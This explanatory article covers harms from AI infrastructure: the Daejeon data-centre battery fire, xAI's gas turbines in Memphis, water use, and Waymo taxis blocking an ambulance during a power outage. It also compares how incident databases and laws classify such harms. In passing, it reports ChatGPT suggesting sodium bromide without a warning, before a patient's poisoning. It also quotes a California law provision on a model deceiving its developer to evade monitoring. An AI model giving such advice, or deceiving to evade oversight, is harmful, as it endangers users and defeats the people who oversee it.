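# Harms from the hardware, energy and infrastructure behind AI systems

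## What counts as harm from infrastructure

Artificial intelligence (AI) software depends on physical infrastructure: computer chips, the buildings that hold them, an electricity supply, cooling equipment, communication networks and, for driverless cars, the vehicle itself. This infrastructure can harm people by polluting the air, catching fire or failing, even when the software works correctly. Research on AI safety deals mostly with harm from the behaviour of models, the trained programs that turn an input, such as a question or a camera image, into an output, such as an answer or a steering command.

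Two events from 2025 illustrate the difference. In one, doctors reported on a 60-year-old man who went to a hospital emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. For three months he had replaced table salt with sodium bromide, which he bought online after consulting the chatbot ChatGPT about removing chloride from his diet. According to *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), his bromide level was 1,700 milligrams per litre, against a normal maximum of 7.3. He hallucinated, tried to escape from the ward and stayed in hospital for three weeks. The doctors never saw his conversation with ChatGPT. When they asked an older version what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide and gave no specific health warning.

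The other event was a fire on 26 September 2025 at a data centre in Daejeon, South Korea, which housed much of the national government's computing. It started when a lithium-ion battery sparked while workers were replacing batteries in a fifth-floor server room. The fire destroyed 384 batteries and took 647 government systems offline, including 436 public services (The Korea Times, 2025). One worker suffered minor burns. State auditors later found that unlicensed subcontractors had done the work without cutting power to the battery rack. Services took 95 days to return fully to normal, and the auditors put the damage at 351.1 billion won, nearly six times the data centre's own estimate (The Korea Times, *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire*, 2026).

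Safety engineers would call the live battery rack a hazard, a condition that could lead to harm but has not yet done so. The fire was an incident, an event in which harm occurred or nearly occurred. AI incident databases have different rules about what must have caused an event for it to be listed. The distinction between hazards and incidents matters because people can remove a hazard before anything happens. Five months before the fire, South Korea's fire agency had decided to inspect the Daejeon site, but an official there turned the inspectors away because the server rooms were a security zone.

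### The physical layers

Electricity enters a data centre through its grid connection, the lines and transformers that link the site to the public network. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026), a survey of the engineering, reports that a large AI site draws tens to hundreds of megawatts. An uninterruptible power supply (UPS), a set of batteries and switching equipment, keeps the data centre running during a disturbance until generators start or the grid recovers. The batteries in Daejeon belonged to a UPS. Generators, which usually burn diesel or gas, take over in longer outages, and some sites also run gas turbines for everyday power.

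The building distributes this power to racks, tall frames that each hold a stack of servers. A server is a computer with its own processors, memory and storage. In AI servers, accelerators do most of the arithmetic. These are chips that perform very many simple calculations at once, and the most common type is the graphics processing unit (GPU). Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so every rack needs cooling. Fans and chilled air were enough for older data centres. Cruzes puts the limit of air cooling at roughly 20 to 30 kilowatts per rack, about the draw of ten electric ovens. GPU racks now commonly exceed that limit, so operators pipe liquid to the chips or immerse the servers in liquid.

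Networks connect the layers. They let thousands of accelerators inside the building work on one calculation, and they link the model to its users outside. A driverless car adds a vehicle body, with its battery, motor, brakes and sensors, and an onboard computer. This computer runs most of the automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that drive the vehicle without a human driver. The car still depends on a mobile network for remote assistance, in which people elsewhere respond to requests the vehicle sends.

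### The correct-output test

A harm is an infrastructure harm if it would still have happened had every intended output of the model been correct, as with the fire in Daejeon. The intended output is the one the model would produce on equipment that computes without error. Harms that came from what the model said, decided or did, such as the man's bromide poisoning, are behavioural harms.

If ChatGPT had warned the man plainly that sodium bromide is poisonous to eat, he would probably have kept using table salt, so his illness counts as a behavioural harm. This classification is somewhat uncertain because nobody knows what he read without the conversation log, and the doctors thought the passage about swapping chloride for bromide was likely about other uses, such as cleaning.

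The fire is easier to classify because no model output played any part in it. It also shows a weakness in the test, which a harm can pass without having anything to do with AI. The Daejeon servers ran government websites and administrative networks, so the fire is evidence about AI only by analogy, to the extent that AI data centres keep similar batteries for the same purpose.

### Three routes to harm

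Infrastructure can harm people even when it works as designed. Generators and turbines emit exhaust, cooling fans make noise, and some cooling systems evaporate large amounts of water. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of the energy that language models use beyond their initial training, estimates that the computing work it covers consumed 15,887 kilolitres of water, about as much as an average American uses in 140 years. Power plants consumed all of this water while generating electricity, because the data centre used closed-loop cooling and evaporated none on site. A data centre with evaporative cooling towers would have used more water for the same work. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* points out that two data centres can run an identical AI workload and have very different water footprints. One could strain a local water supply while the other did not, even if they produced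 the same outputs.

Infrastructure can cause harm while working normally, which is easy to overlook if safety is understood as the absence of breakdowns. Lin and Zhang (2025), in *From Failure Modes to Reliability Awareness in Generative and Agentic AI System*, follow engineering standards in defining reliability as the ability to perform required functions under stated conditions. By that definition, a turbine that runs all year without a fault is reliable even if its exhaust harms people downwind. Some risk researchers do count normal operation as a danger. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) lists energy-intensive data centres as a hazard, notes that it is "not tied to AI model capabilities", and stresses that the people harmed may have no part in making or using the AI.

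Infrastructure can also fail and interrupt a service. The harm then depends less on the equipment than on what people were using it for. The Daejeon fire caused one minor injury at the site, but it also shut down the system through which South Korean doctors and laboratories report infectious diseases, so health officials had to collect urgent notifications by telephone. An outage of the same length at a data centre that served only video games would have been a nuisance.

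Finally, a hardware fault can change what the model outputs. Lin and Zhang describe how cosmic radiation or electrical interference can flip a single bit in a computer's memory. If that bit belongs to the model's weights, the numbers it learnt in training, the model may systematically misclassify its inputs. Engineers call this silent data corruption when no error signal accompanies the wrong result. In one of Lin and Zhang's examples, a GPU with corrupted memory distorts the analysis of MRI scans and leads to wrong diagnoses, although they cite no particular hospital or patient. The word "intended" in the test matters most in such a case. The error would look like the model's mistake to the patient, and probably to the first investigator, but the model would have read the scan correctly on sound hardware, so the harm belongs to the infrastructure.

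### A car that stops in front of an ambulance

The test is hard to apply to the events of 20 December 2025 in San Francisco. A fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30 per cent of the city, and more than 1,500 Waymo driverless taxis stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes. The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, recorded that at least three of them directly hindered emergency services. Stalled taxis delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire.

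Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask remote assistance for confirmation before going on. In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo explained that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that the outage also caused a spike in requests, and the backlog delayed replies. The company said it had introduced the confirmations out of caution. On this account, each car behaved as designed when it was unsure and stopped to wait for advice. If "correct" means "as designed", the outputs were correct and the delay to the ambulance was an infrastructure harm.

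An example from automated driving shows why that meaning of "correct" should be rejected. Engineers use the term minimal risk condition for the stable state, usually a stop, that a vehicle should reach when it cannot continue its trip. A proposal on the website of Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2022) splits the term in two. The attainable condition is the best stop that the driving system can manage. The expected condition is the stop that the vehicle and the road allow, regardless of the driving system's limits. If a driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, stopping in the lane satisfies both. If a collision with a deer destroys the sensors, stopping in the lane may be the best the system can do, but the system has still failed, because the vehicle could physically have reached the shoulder. Without the distinction, the standard would be circular, because whatever the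 system managed to do would count as what it should have done.

By the expected condition, a taxi with working wheels and brakes that waits in a live lane has not produced a correct output. The US vehicle safety regulator, NHTSA, takes a similar view. In a July 2026 letter to developers about driverless cars that had blocked ambulances or driven into emergency scenes, it called the inability to detect and respond to such scenes a "functional insufficiency" and denied that the scenes were rare edge cases (NHTSA, 2026). As a remedy, Waymo began sending its cars software updates with information about regional outages so that they could more decisively cross junctions where the traffic lights were out, which suggests that better driving decisions alone would have prevented some of the blockage.

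Yet the traffic jams would not have happened without the power cut. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the outage knocked out mobile networks as well as traffic signals. Bryant Walker Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, written before Waymo gave its explanation, considered three possibilities: the cars could not reach remote assistance at all, they rejected the advice they received, or the company had no adequate way to manage more requests than its staff could answer. Waymo's account supports the third. Outsiders cannot judge how much of the delay came from having too few staff, because the company declined to tell the city's supervisors how many remote operators it had for each car.

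The ambulance delay therefore had two causes, and removing either would probably have let the ambulance through. Classifying the delay under one heading would leave out one of them. Axios' *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting* (2026) describes a simpler case from March 2026, in which a Waymo car blocked a street in front of an ambulance on its way to the shooting. The car moved after at least a minute, once a police officer had spoken to the company through the car's speaker. No power failure was involved, so under the test the harm is behavioural.

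The San Francisco case was also an example of a common-cause failure, in which one event disables several components or safeguards that people had assumed would fail independently. Suppose that traffic signals and the mobile network each fail on one day in a thousand. If the failures are independent, both happen on the same day only once in a million days, and a designer might reasonably ignore the combination. If a power cut causes both, they could coincide on as many as one day in a thousand. Cars would then need the most remote help when the network is least able to carry it.

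### AI's share of shared infrastructure

Some physical problems are particular to AI. Thousands of accelerators work in step, so the power draw of an AI data centre can rise or fall by megawatts within a second. *AI Data Centers and Power System Sustainability* (2026) describes such swings as rare in traditional facilities. AI clusters also use more electricity and give off more heat in the same floor space. Other harms, such as UPS battery fires, are common to all computing.

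Most of the pollution, water use and electricity demand lies between these extremes, and it is difficult to divide between AI and ordinary computing because the two often share a building. De Vries-Gao's *The carbon and water footprints of data centers* found that data-centre operators' environmental reports do not separate them, so outsiders have to estimate AI's share from figures for data centres in general. VU Amsterdam's *AI’s hidden carbon and water footprint* (2025) estimates that AI accounted for 15 to 20 per cent of the world's data-centre electricity use in 2024. Such figures are uncertain. *The environmental impact of ICT* (2026) notes that published estimates vary widely, partly because there is little data on the energy use of each workload and partly because researchers define AI differently.

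Even with better meters, the harm attributed to AI would depend on how it is calculated. For example, a data centre might run 80 megawatts of ordinary cloud services, then add 20 megawatts of AI chips and buy gas turbines to power them. Dividing the site's total electricity use in proportion makes AI responsible for a fifth of the turbine exhaust. Comparing the site with what it would have been without AI makes AI responsible for all of it. Both calculations are legitimate, but they measure different things. A percentage hardly makes sense for a fire in a shared battery room. Measurements taken at a data centre's fence are therefore good evidence about the data centre, but they are evidence about AI only when someone knows what the machines inside were doing or why the operator built the power plant.

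### The question for the evidence

Developers increasingly defend advanced AI with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. A developer might argue that the model refuses dangerous requests, that a second program monitors its outputs, and that a human can intervene if both fail. Every step concerns what the model does, which leaves open whether safety arguments centred on model behaviour miss something important.

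AI developers may not need to address these harms themselves. Fire codes, pollution permits and vehicle regulations already apply to much of this equipment, and repeating their contents might only add paperwork. This argument is weaker where the other rules do not work in practice, as in Daejeon, where inspectors never got inside. It is weakest where an infrastructure failure disables a safeguard that the case for the AI system's safe behaviour relies on. In San Francisco, the human who could intervene had to be reached over a network link, and other cars were ahead in the queue.

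## What incident databases record and leave out

Several organisations collect reports of harm from AI, and each has a rule about what part the AI must have played in an event. These rules are fairly consistent for a driverless car that hits a pedestrian it failed to recognise, but they differ for a turbine that pollutes the air while the AI model it powers works perfectly. The number of recorded infrastructure harms therefore depends heavily on which collection is used.

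### Three admission rules

The AI Incident Database is a public archive in which editors turn news stories, court filings and official notices into numbered incidents. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played an important part. Editors leave out an event if the same harm would probably have occurred in much the same way without the AI system, which can include sensors, mechanical parts and human operators. The event must also be specific enough for an editor to state what happened, to whom and in what setting. A vulnerability or a general concern counts only as an "issue".

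An outage counts as an incident only if a source documents a serious consequence, such as an interruption of emergency care or a material financial loss. Routine downtime does not qualify, even if many users complain.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, has a wider definition. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) covers any "event, circumstance or series of events" in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm may be to health, the operation of critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. Much of this wording can cover harms from infrastructure. "Development" includes training a model before anyone uses it, "indirectly" can include injuries caused by a power plant that supplies the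 model, and a "circumstance" need not happen on a particular date. The OECD is stricter about near misses, which it classes as hazards, whereas the AI Incident Database counts them as incidents.

The narrowest rule comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) counts a harm as an AI harm only if it is directly linked to the behaviour of an AI system. If the AI is merely part of a larger system that caused the harm, that is not enough. The paper gives the example of a driverless metro train that crashed into a wall in Delhi in 2017. Staff had failed to apply the brakes after a maintenance check, so the crash was not an AI harm under this rule, even though AI drove the train. The paper does count damage to the natural environment, and names pollution as its most likely form.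 A polluting turbine fails the test only because its pollution has no direct link to an AI system's behaviour.

CSET's rule excludes most infrastructure harms because they don't result from something the AI system did. The exception is a hardware fault that corrupts an output, since the system still produced that output.

CSET's researchers have applied their definition to part of the AI Incident Database, and some incidents did not meet it. Of 28 annotated incidents in transport and storage, 21 met the definition, according to the database's *CSETv1 Charts*.

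### Five events under three rules

Five events show how much the rules differ. In the first, Elon Musk's company xAI used gas turbines in Memphis, Tennessee, to power the supercomputer that trains its chatbot Grok. The AI Incident Database records this as *Incident 1144*. Two more come from the OECD's online monitor of AI incidents. *AI-Induced Power Fluctuations Damage Data Center Infrastructure* covers wear and damage to batteries, generators and cooling units from the fluctuating power demand of AI computing, and *AI Data Center Expansion Drives Increased Carbon Emissions in the US* covers growing greenhouse gas emissions. The other two are a chatbot outage and a robotaxi fleet stoppage like the one in San Francisco.

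In the table, "recorded" and "labelled" mark the database's own decisions. The other verdicts are inferred from the written rules, and an editor could dispute some of them.

| Event | AI Incident Database | OECD | CSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas turbines for an AI supercomputer in Memphis | Recorded as an incident | Labelled an incident | Out: the exhaust has no link to what the model does |
| Equipment damaged by AI power swings | In if a source describes a specific case of damage; otherwise an issue | Labelled an incident | Probably out: the electrical load does the damage, whatever the model's outputs |
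| Rising emissions from data centres | An issue at most, because there is no specific event | Labelled an incident | Out: no link to behaviour |
| Chatbot outage | Out, unless a source documents a serious consequence | In only if one of the listed harms follows | Out if a server failed and the chatbot's behaviour played no part |
| Robotaxi fleet stoppage | In: blocked traffic ordinarily qualifies | In if harm follows, such as a delayed ambulance; a hazard if it plausibly could | In if the cars' decision to stop caused harm or could have; out if they merely lost power |

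The databases come closest to agreeing on the robotaxis, because stopping in a traffic lane is something the car itself does. Power swings are harder to place under CSET's rule than the table suggests. They arise from the way AI computing runs, and someone could argue that this pattern is part of the system's behaviour. The OECD's monitor similarly describes the AI's role as "pivotal". But the same chips could produce the same swings regardless of how well the model being trained worked, which is a good reason to treat the damage as an infrastructure harm.

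### The Memphis turbines as a record

Incident 1144 is the clearest infrastructure harm in the archive, and the archive's rules do not settle whether it belongs there. xAI would have had no reason to bring in the turbines without the supercomputer, so the event passes the counterfactual test. But Atherton and McGregor also tell editors to exclude a leak of employee data from a company's AI programme if ordinary access controls were at fault, because AI is then the purpose of the programme and not the mechanism of the harm. One could describe the turbines in the same way. The editors still admitted the incident, and the 2026 guide adds "environmental quality" to the interests that a record can list as harmed, which suggests that they mean to keep admitting such cases.

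According to the record, the site allegedly ran 33 methane turbines with a permit for only 15, and reportedly emitted nitrogen oxides and formaldehyde in a predominantly Black neighbourhood that already had pollution problems. The archive collects public allegations and does not investigate each one, so the record is evidence that people made these claims. Readers can look for the basis of the claims in the nine news reports attached to the record. Estimating how much the turbines added to the pollution that residents breathed requires air measurements and models.

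Some of the record's fields fit the case badly. It lists "Methane gas turbines" and "Industrial emissions control" as implicated AI systems, though neither is AI. Its incident date is 5 June 2024, when the project was announced according to the editors' timeline, before the supercomputer began operating. A language model labelled the harm "post-deployment", which in this scheme means that end users already had the product, but the record's title and description are about turbines that power training. These errors are small, but anyone using the archive to study when infrastructure harms begin would get the wrong answer for this case.

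A companion record, the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1677*, concerns the turbines that xAI installed across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, from August 2025. Its title calls them "unpermitted", but its description adds that Mississippi regulators consider them temporary and exempt from air permits. Civil-rights groups dispute this and have sued, and the US Justice Department has asked the court to dismiss the case. A researcher who counted incidents by title would treat a contested legal claim as fact. The record is still useful because it leads directly to the groups' legal notice, their complaint and the government's response.

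### Machine-written reasons

The OECD's monitor uses software instead of editors to gather news stories, group them into entries, label each entry an incident or a hazard, and write a short reason for the label. The OECD warns readers not to treat the results as its official view. The reasons given for infrastructure entries often contradict each other.

The two articles shown in OECD's *Elon Musk's xAI Facility Criticized for Polluting Memphis* (2025) illustrate the problem. The software classifies one as an AI incident on the grounds that running the AI system increased power demand and therefore pollution. For the other, it attributes the harm to turbine exhaust and identifies no harm from anything the AI system produced or did. The software in effect applied the OECD's rule to the first article and something like CSET's to the second.

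The entry on rising carbon emissions first states that the article describes no direct or indirect harm from AI systems malfunctioning or being misused. The same paragraph then describes the emissions as an indirect consequence of AI use and labels them an incident. That label is defensible under the OECD's definition, which covers ordinary use and does not require the malfunction or misuse that the entry first considers.

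The summary of OECD's *AI Data Centers Drive Environmental and Community Harm Through Massive Resource Consumption* describes significant harm that is already happening, but the entry is labelled a "hazard", which means that no harm has occurred. This mismatch seems to come from how the software groups articles. The reason given for the entry as a whole matches the one given for an article about future limits of the electricity grid. The software classified three of the entry's five articles as being about hazards, one as being about an incident, and one as background information.

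The OECD's *AI Data Centers Targeted in Iran Conflict and Face Environmental Backlash* (2026) combines two unrelated subjects, attacks on data centres and public opposition to them. One reason given for the entry's label is that no actual harm has occurred, but that reason covers only the opposition, so the label would mislead anyone searching for attacks.

The wording of news coverage also affects which incidents are recorded. In August 2026 the monitor listed unpermitted gas generators at a site in Vineland, New Jersey. OECD's *AI Data Center in New Jersey Causes Pollution and Violates Environmental Laws* (2026) infers that an AI system was present because the article described the site as an AI data centre. The monitor might never have listed identical generators if the local newspaper had called the site simply a data centre.

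Finally, the monitor can turn one continuing story into many entries. OECD's *xAI Data Center's Methane Turbines Cause Pollution and Health Harm in Memphis* (2025) came three months after the first entry on the Memphis turbines. A ruling by the US Environmental Protection Agency led to OECD's *EPA Rules xAI Illegally Powered AI Data Centers, Causing Pollution in Memphis* (2026), and a civil-rights lawsuit over Southaven led to OECD's *NAACP Sues xAI Over Illegal Gas Turbine Use for AI Data Center* (2026). When the company, by then called SpaceXAI, promised to remove its turbines by July 2027, the monitor added OECD's *SpaceXAI Data Centers Cause Environmental Harm Through Unpermitted Gas Turbines* (2026). The monitor therefore has at least five entries where the AI Incident Database has two incidents, because the database's editors attach later lawsuits and rulings to the original record.

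### How many records concern the environment

The most widely used scheme for sorting AI risks, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), has seven domains, each with several subdomains. According to the AI Incident Database, subdomain 6.6, environmental harm, covers damage from developing and running AI systems, including damage from the energy use of data centres and the materials in AI hardware. No subdomain deals with fires or power failures. An outage would probably have to be filed under "lack of capability or robustness", which also covers models that give poor answers.

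*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) uses the MIT scheme to compare the risks that worry developers, the risks that worry researchers and the incidents recorded in the AI Incident Database by January 2025. The developers' risks came from model cards, the descriptions that developers publish alongside their models, on the sharing platform Hugging Face. About 64,000 of roughly 461,000 cards had a section on risks. The language model GPT-4o extracted the risks and assigned each to a category. The researchers' risks came from MIT's collection of risks from published frameworks, which people had already classified by hand.

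| Source | Items | Environmental harm | All socioeconomic and environmental harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' model cards | 37,401 mentions of risks | 39 (0.1%) | 195 (0.5%) |
| Research frameworks | 967 risks | 33 (3.4%) | 175 (18.1%) |
| AI Incident Database | 869 incidents | 0 | 31 (3.6%) |

The zero has several possible explanations. The software had to assign each incident to a single domain, so a case with some environmental damage could have been counted elsewhere. Rao and colleagues think that systemic harms take longer to appear, are harder to trace and make the news less often, and they regard the researchers' concern as forward-looking. The figures are consistent with that view, but they would also be consistent with researchers exaggerating environmental harm, because a database that rarely includes such events can't be used to distinguish between the two.

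The developers' figure of 37,401 mentions includes duplicates, and most risk sections on Hugging Face are copies of one another. The person who writes a model card may also not know which data centres will run the model or what powers them.

Later counts remain low. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) reports that MIT's AI Incident Tracker, which classifies the records of the AI Incident Database, held 1,498 incidents on 10 June 2026. Only 24 of them (1.6 per cent) fell in the socioeconomic and environmental domain, which also includes job losses and concentration of power, so subdomain 6.6 can account for at most 24 incidents. In the version of the tracker online in April 2026, only one incident had a score above "negligible" for direct environmental damage.

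The two counts for the wider domain are inconsistent. Rao and colleagues found 31 such incidents among 869, while the tracker had 24 among 1,498, so the category shrank even as the archive grew by more than 600 incidents. Most of that difference must come from the classifiers. The tracker also relies on a language model. In *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, Mylius (2025), who built the tool, estimated from spot checks that its severity rating was one or two points away from a human's for about a fifth of incidents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative has since reported that the tool agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other. Even so, with only a couple of dozen cases, classifying a few incidents differently would change the total considerably.

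Small numbers also make one newer analysis easy to misread. Giudici and colleagues ranked ten types of harm in the tracker using Gini indices, which measure how unevenly something is distributed, and environmental and infrastructure harm were among the highest. The ranking does not show which harms were most common or worst, because a type of harm can score high when nearly all its incidents have the same severity rating, even if that rating is "no harm". Giudici and colleagues suggest only that high-scoring categories may deserve a closer look.

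Drawing on the public instead of the press does not necessarily fill the gap. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) built a list of AI harms from Reddit comments and compared it with the MIT scheme. Environmental harm was among the subdomains the list did not cover at all. People who discuss AI online seem mostly to describe what it does to its users, and the neighbours of a power plant may not think their complaint is about AI.

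### Why the counts cannot give rates

Calculating an incident rate requires a count of events and a measure of exposure, such as turbine-hours, battery-years or miles driven. Incident databases have no measure of exposure, and they count only the events that reach them. The number of records is roughly the exposure multiplied by the true rate and by the chance that an event is recorded, so none of the three can be worked out from that number alone.

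Suppose two operators run the same number of generators and each breaks its pollution limits 20 times a year. One is in a large city, where reporters cover ten of the breaches. The other is in a rural county with no newspaper, where only one breach becomes public. If every published case enters the database, the urban operator will appear to break its limits ten times as often as the rural one, although their actual rates are the same.

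The chance that a harm is recorded varies widely. Hoffmann and Frase found that more than 99 per cent of the reports in the AI Incident Database were in English as of March 2023, and thought that it probably over-represented newsworthy harms. Atherton and McGregor add that harms that occur inside private organisations or arise from routine administration may be missing. Atherton told TIME that all the world's reporting is "a fraction of the lived realities" of people harmed by AI. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* treats its trends as only indicative because reporting is voluntary. Its tracker had grown to 1,600 incidents by November 2026.

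Infrastructure harms are probably less likely than most AI harms to be recorded in incident databases. A user can show a journalist the transcript of a chatbot's bad advice, but a failed battery is behind a security fence, and the operator has little reason to publicise it. Pollution that continues for years has no single day on which it becomes news, and the people who breathe it may not know that the building next door runs AI. The near-absence of infrastructure harms from these databases is therefore weak evidence that they are rare. The records do show that particular kinds of harm have been alleged, and one well-documented case shows that a kind of harm is possible.

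### Medical devices

Hardware failures are easier to find in incident records where the law requires reports about a whole product. In the United States, manufacturers must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when a medical device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could do so if it happened again. The duty applies whichever component is at fault, so it covers a broken detector as well as a bad algorithm.

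Lyell, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *More than algorithms*, examined 266 safety events involving devices that use machine learning, reported between 2015 and October 2021. Problems with the data entering the device contributed to 82 per cent of them, far more than the algorithm or any other cause. About 16 per cent of the events involved harm, and another 66 per cent were hazards that could have led to it. Problems with the device made up 93 per cent of events, but problems with how people used it were about four times as likely to cause harm.

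The 82 per cent is not a count of hardware failures, because a bad image can result from the patient moving as well as from a faulty detector. The study does show that when reporting covers the whole device, many of the problems reported arise before the algorithm processes the data. An archive that collected reports only on the model's behaviour could easily have recorded the same events as algorithmic errors, or omitted them.

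Even compulsory reporting does not produce failure rates. The FDA warns that its reports can be incomplete or unverified, and that nobody can calculate a device's failure rate from them alone, because they don't include the number of devices in use.

### Would a data-centre fire be reportable?

Laws on AI now include their own definitions of an incident. The European Union's AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of four outcomes: death or serious harm to health; a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights; or "serious harm to property or the environment", as quoted in *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025). The list closely resembles the OECD's. Perset and Aranda aligned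 their definition of a serious AI incident with a draft of the Act.

If a fire like the one in Daejeon broke out at a European data centre that ran AI, the damage to the building would be serious harm to property, but the fire alone would probably not count because the AI system would not have led to it. It could count if it shut down an AI system that hospitals used to prioritise emergency patients, and someone died as a result. The Act defines an AI system as "machine-based", which supports treating the loss of its servers as a malfunction of the system. Even then, the main reporting duty applies to providers of systems that the Act classes as high-risk, a category that includes emergency triage but not most chatbots. Disruption of critical infrastructure would be a difficult ground to use because it must be irreversible, and even the services lost in Daejeon eventually came back.

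California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, is much narrower. It requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident", of which there are four kinds:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them without authorisation, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, turns into actual harm;
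- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

An accidental battery fire fits none of these descriptions, even if it kills many people, unless the model's own conduct caused it. A break-in at a data centre could fit one if the intruders took the weights and someone was hurt as a result. The law's threshold for catastrophic risk is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of property damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve the model in specified conduct, such as helping someone to make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evading its developer's control.

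According to TIME, both laws require only the most serious or safety-critical incidents to be reported. For infrastructure, the obstacle is often the cause of an incident rather than its severity. A fire could meet any severity threshold and still fall outside the definition because the AI did not cause it. The operator would normally have to deal with fire and workplace-safety authorities instead, whose files need not mention that the building housed AI.

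## Fires, outages and attacks at data centres

Police investigations, company filings and industry surveys record fires, failed cooling and power cuts at data centres, but AI incident databases rarely do. These records often describe the cause in detail, and some let researchers estimate how often such events happen. They seldom mention whether the computers were running AI.

### How a battery room burns

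Many operators now use lithium-ion batteries in their UPS equipment because they take up less space than the older lead-acid type. Each battery contains many cells. Inside a cell, a thin separator keeps the positive and negative electrodes apart, and a flammable liquid lets charged particles move between them.

A fire usually starts with a fault in one cell. A manufacturing defect, a blow, overcharging or an external short circuit can overheat the cell or break the separator between its electrodes, letting current flow directly from one to the other. Above a certain temperature, the materials in the cell react with each other and release heat faster than the cell can shed it. This process, called thermal runaway, no longer depends on an electric current, so disconnecting the battery does not stop it.

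The heat then sets off neighbouring cells, spreading the fire from battery to battery. Police in Daejeon found signs of sparking on only six of the 384 batteries, according to Batteries News' *Police probe lithium-ion batteries, conflicting accounts in Daejeon data center fire*, so most of the others probably caught fire from batteries near them. Security-camera footage described in Batteries News' *NIRS data center battery spark triggers chain explosions in Daejeon government compound* shows a first spark near the top of a battery shelf at about 8.16 p.m., followed by a chain of explosions. The temperature inside reached 160°C, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of South Korean government services go offline following data center fire*.

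Overheated cells also release toxic and flammable gas, including hydrogen and carbon monoxide. If the gas catches fire as it escapes, the flames heat more cells. If it collects in a closed room, it can explode.

Many server rooms have systems that put out fires with gas, which doesn't harm electronics. Some of these gases displace oxygen and others mainly cool the flame. Neither approach works well on a battery in thermal runaway, because the common cell types release their own oxygen as they break down and gas removes little heat from inside a battery. Asia Business Daily's *Financial Services Restored* reported that the gas system in Daejeon went off but had no effect. Firefighters there limited their use of water to protect the computers.

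Water cools batteries far better, but it damages any servers it reaches. *Annual outage analysis 2026*, a report by the data-centre advisory firm Uptime Institute (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026), describes very early smoke detection combined with water sprinklers as the most effective way to manage battery fires. It adds that this combination may cause more precautionary shutdowns than some other systems. The share of outages that operators blamed on fire suppression equipment rose by six percentage points in a year.

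A fire in a data centre often stops computing before the flames reach a server. Firefighters want the electricity off before they use water, and safety systems may cut it automatically. The pumps and chillers also stop, so any servers still running soon overheat. Servers that have only lost power can restart later, but data on burnt disks survive only if the operator has a copy. A backup in the same building can burn with the original, which makes the fire a common-cause failure.

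### The fire in Daejeon

The fire at the Daejeon data centre began while contractors were moving ageing batteries from the server floor to the basement as a precaution, according to Talib (2025), *South Korean data center fire sparks a stark reminder*. The batteries dated from 2012 and 2013 and were past their recommended ten years of use, although they had reportedly passed an inspection, according to Asia Business Daily's *Another Lithium Battery Accident... Industry on High Alert*. Asia Business Daily's *Police Deploy Lithium Battery Investigators* reported that officials planned to examine why the centre had not acted on advice to replace them.

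Age may have made the cells less tolerant of rough handling, but the auditors' finding that workers had left the battery rack live is a more direct explanation, because the fire started during the move, after the batteries had been on site for about 11 years. That finding also corrected the first news reports. The day after the fire, Asia Business Daily's headline, *Occurred While Power Was Being Cut Off for Battery Replacement*, implied that the workers were following the safe procedure.

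Firefighters brought the fire under control after about ten hours and put it out after almost 22, according to ESS News' *South Korea hit by ‘digital Pearl Harbor’*. Crews then kept the burnt batteries in tanks of water, as a photograph in The Korea Times shows, because damaged cells can reignite. Police investigated four people on suspicion of negligence: a manager at the data centre, a site manager and a worker from the relocation project, and a representative of the supervising company (BEST Magazine's *South Korea data centre fire halts 647 government services*).

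About 100 people left the building, and the only person reported injured was a man with first-degree burns to his face and arm. The national emergency number kept working, but its video service was unreliable and a computer system for emergency medicine was disrupted, according to Asia Business Daily's *Lithium Battery Fire Causes Disruption of Systems Including Mobile Identification*. The government permanently lost 858 terabytes of data that had no backup, according to ServerNews' *С 2024 года количество пожаров и отключений электропитания ЦОД выросло* (2026). None of these accounts mentions an AI workload or identifies a patient harmed by the outage.

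### New Delhi, a failed chiller and Strasbourg

Early on 5 June 2026, a fire broke out at a data centre in the Greater Kailash district of New Delhi run by STT Global Data Centres, which rents space there to other companies. STT's landlord, Tata Communications, told investors the same day that firefighters had the fire under control and nobody had died. Tata Communications gave no cause and no estimate of the damage, according to IANS's *Fire brought under control at Delhi leased premises, services stable* (2026).

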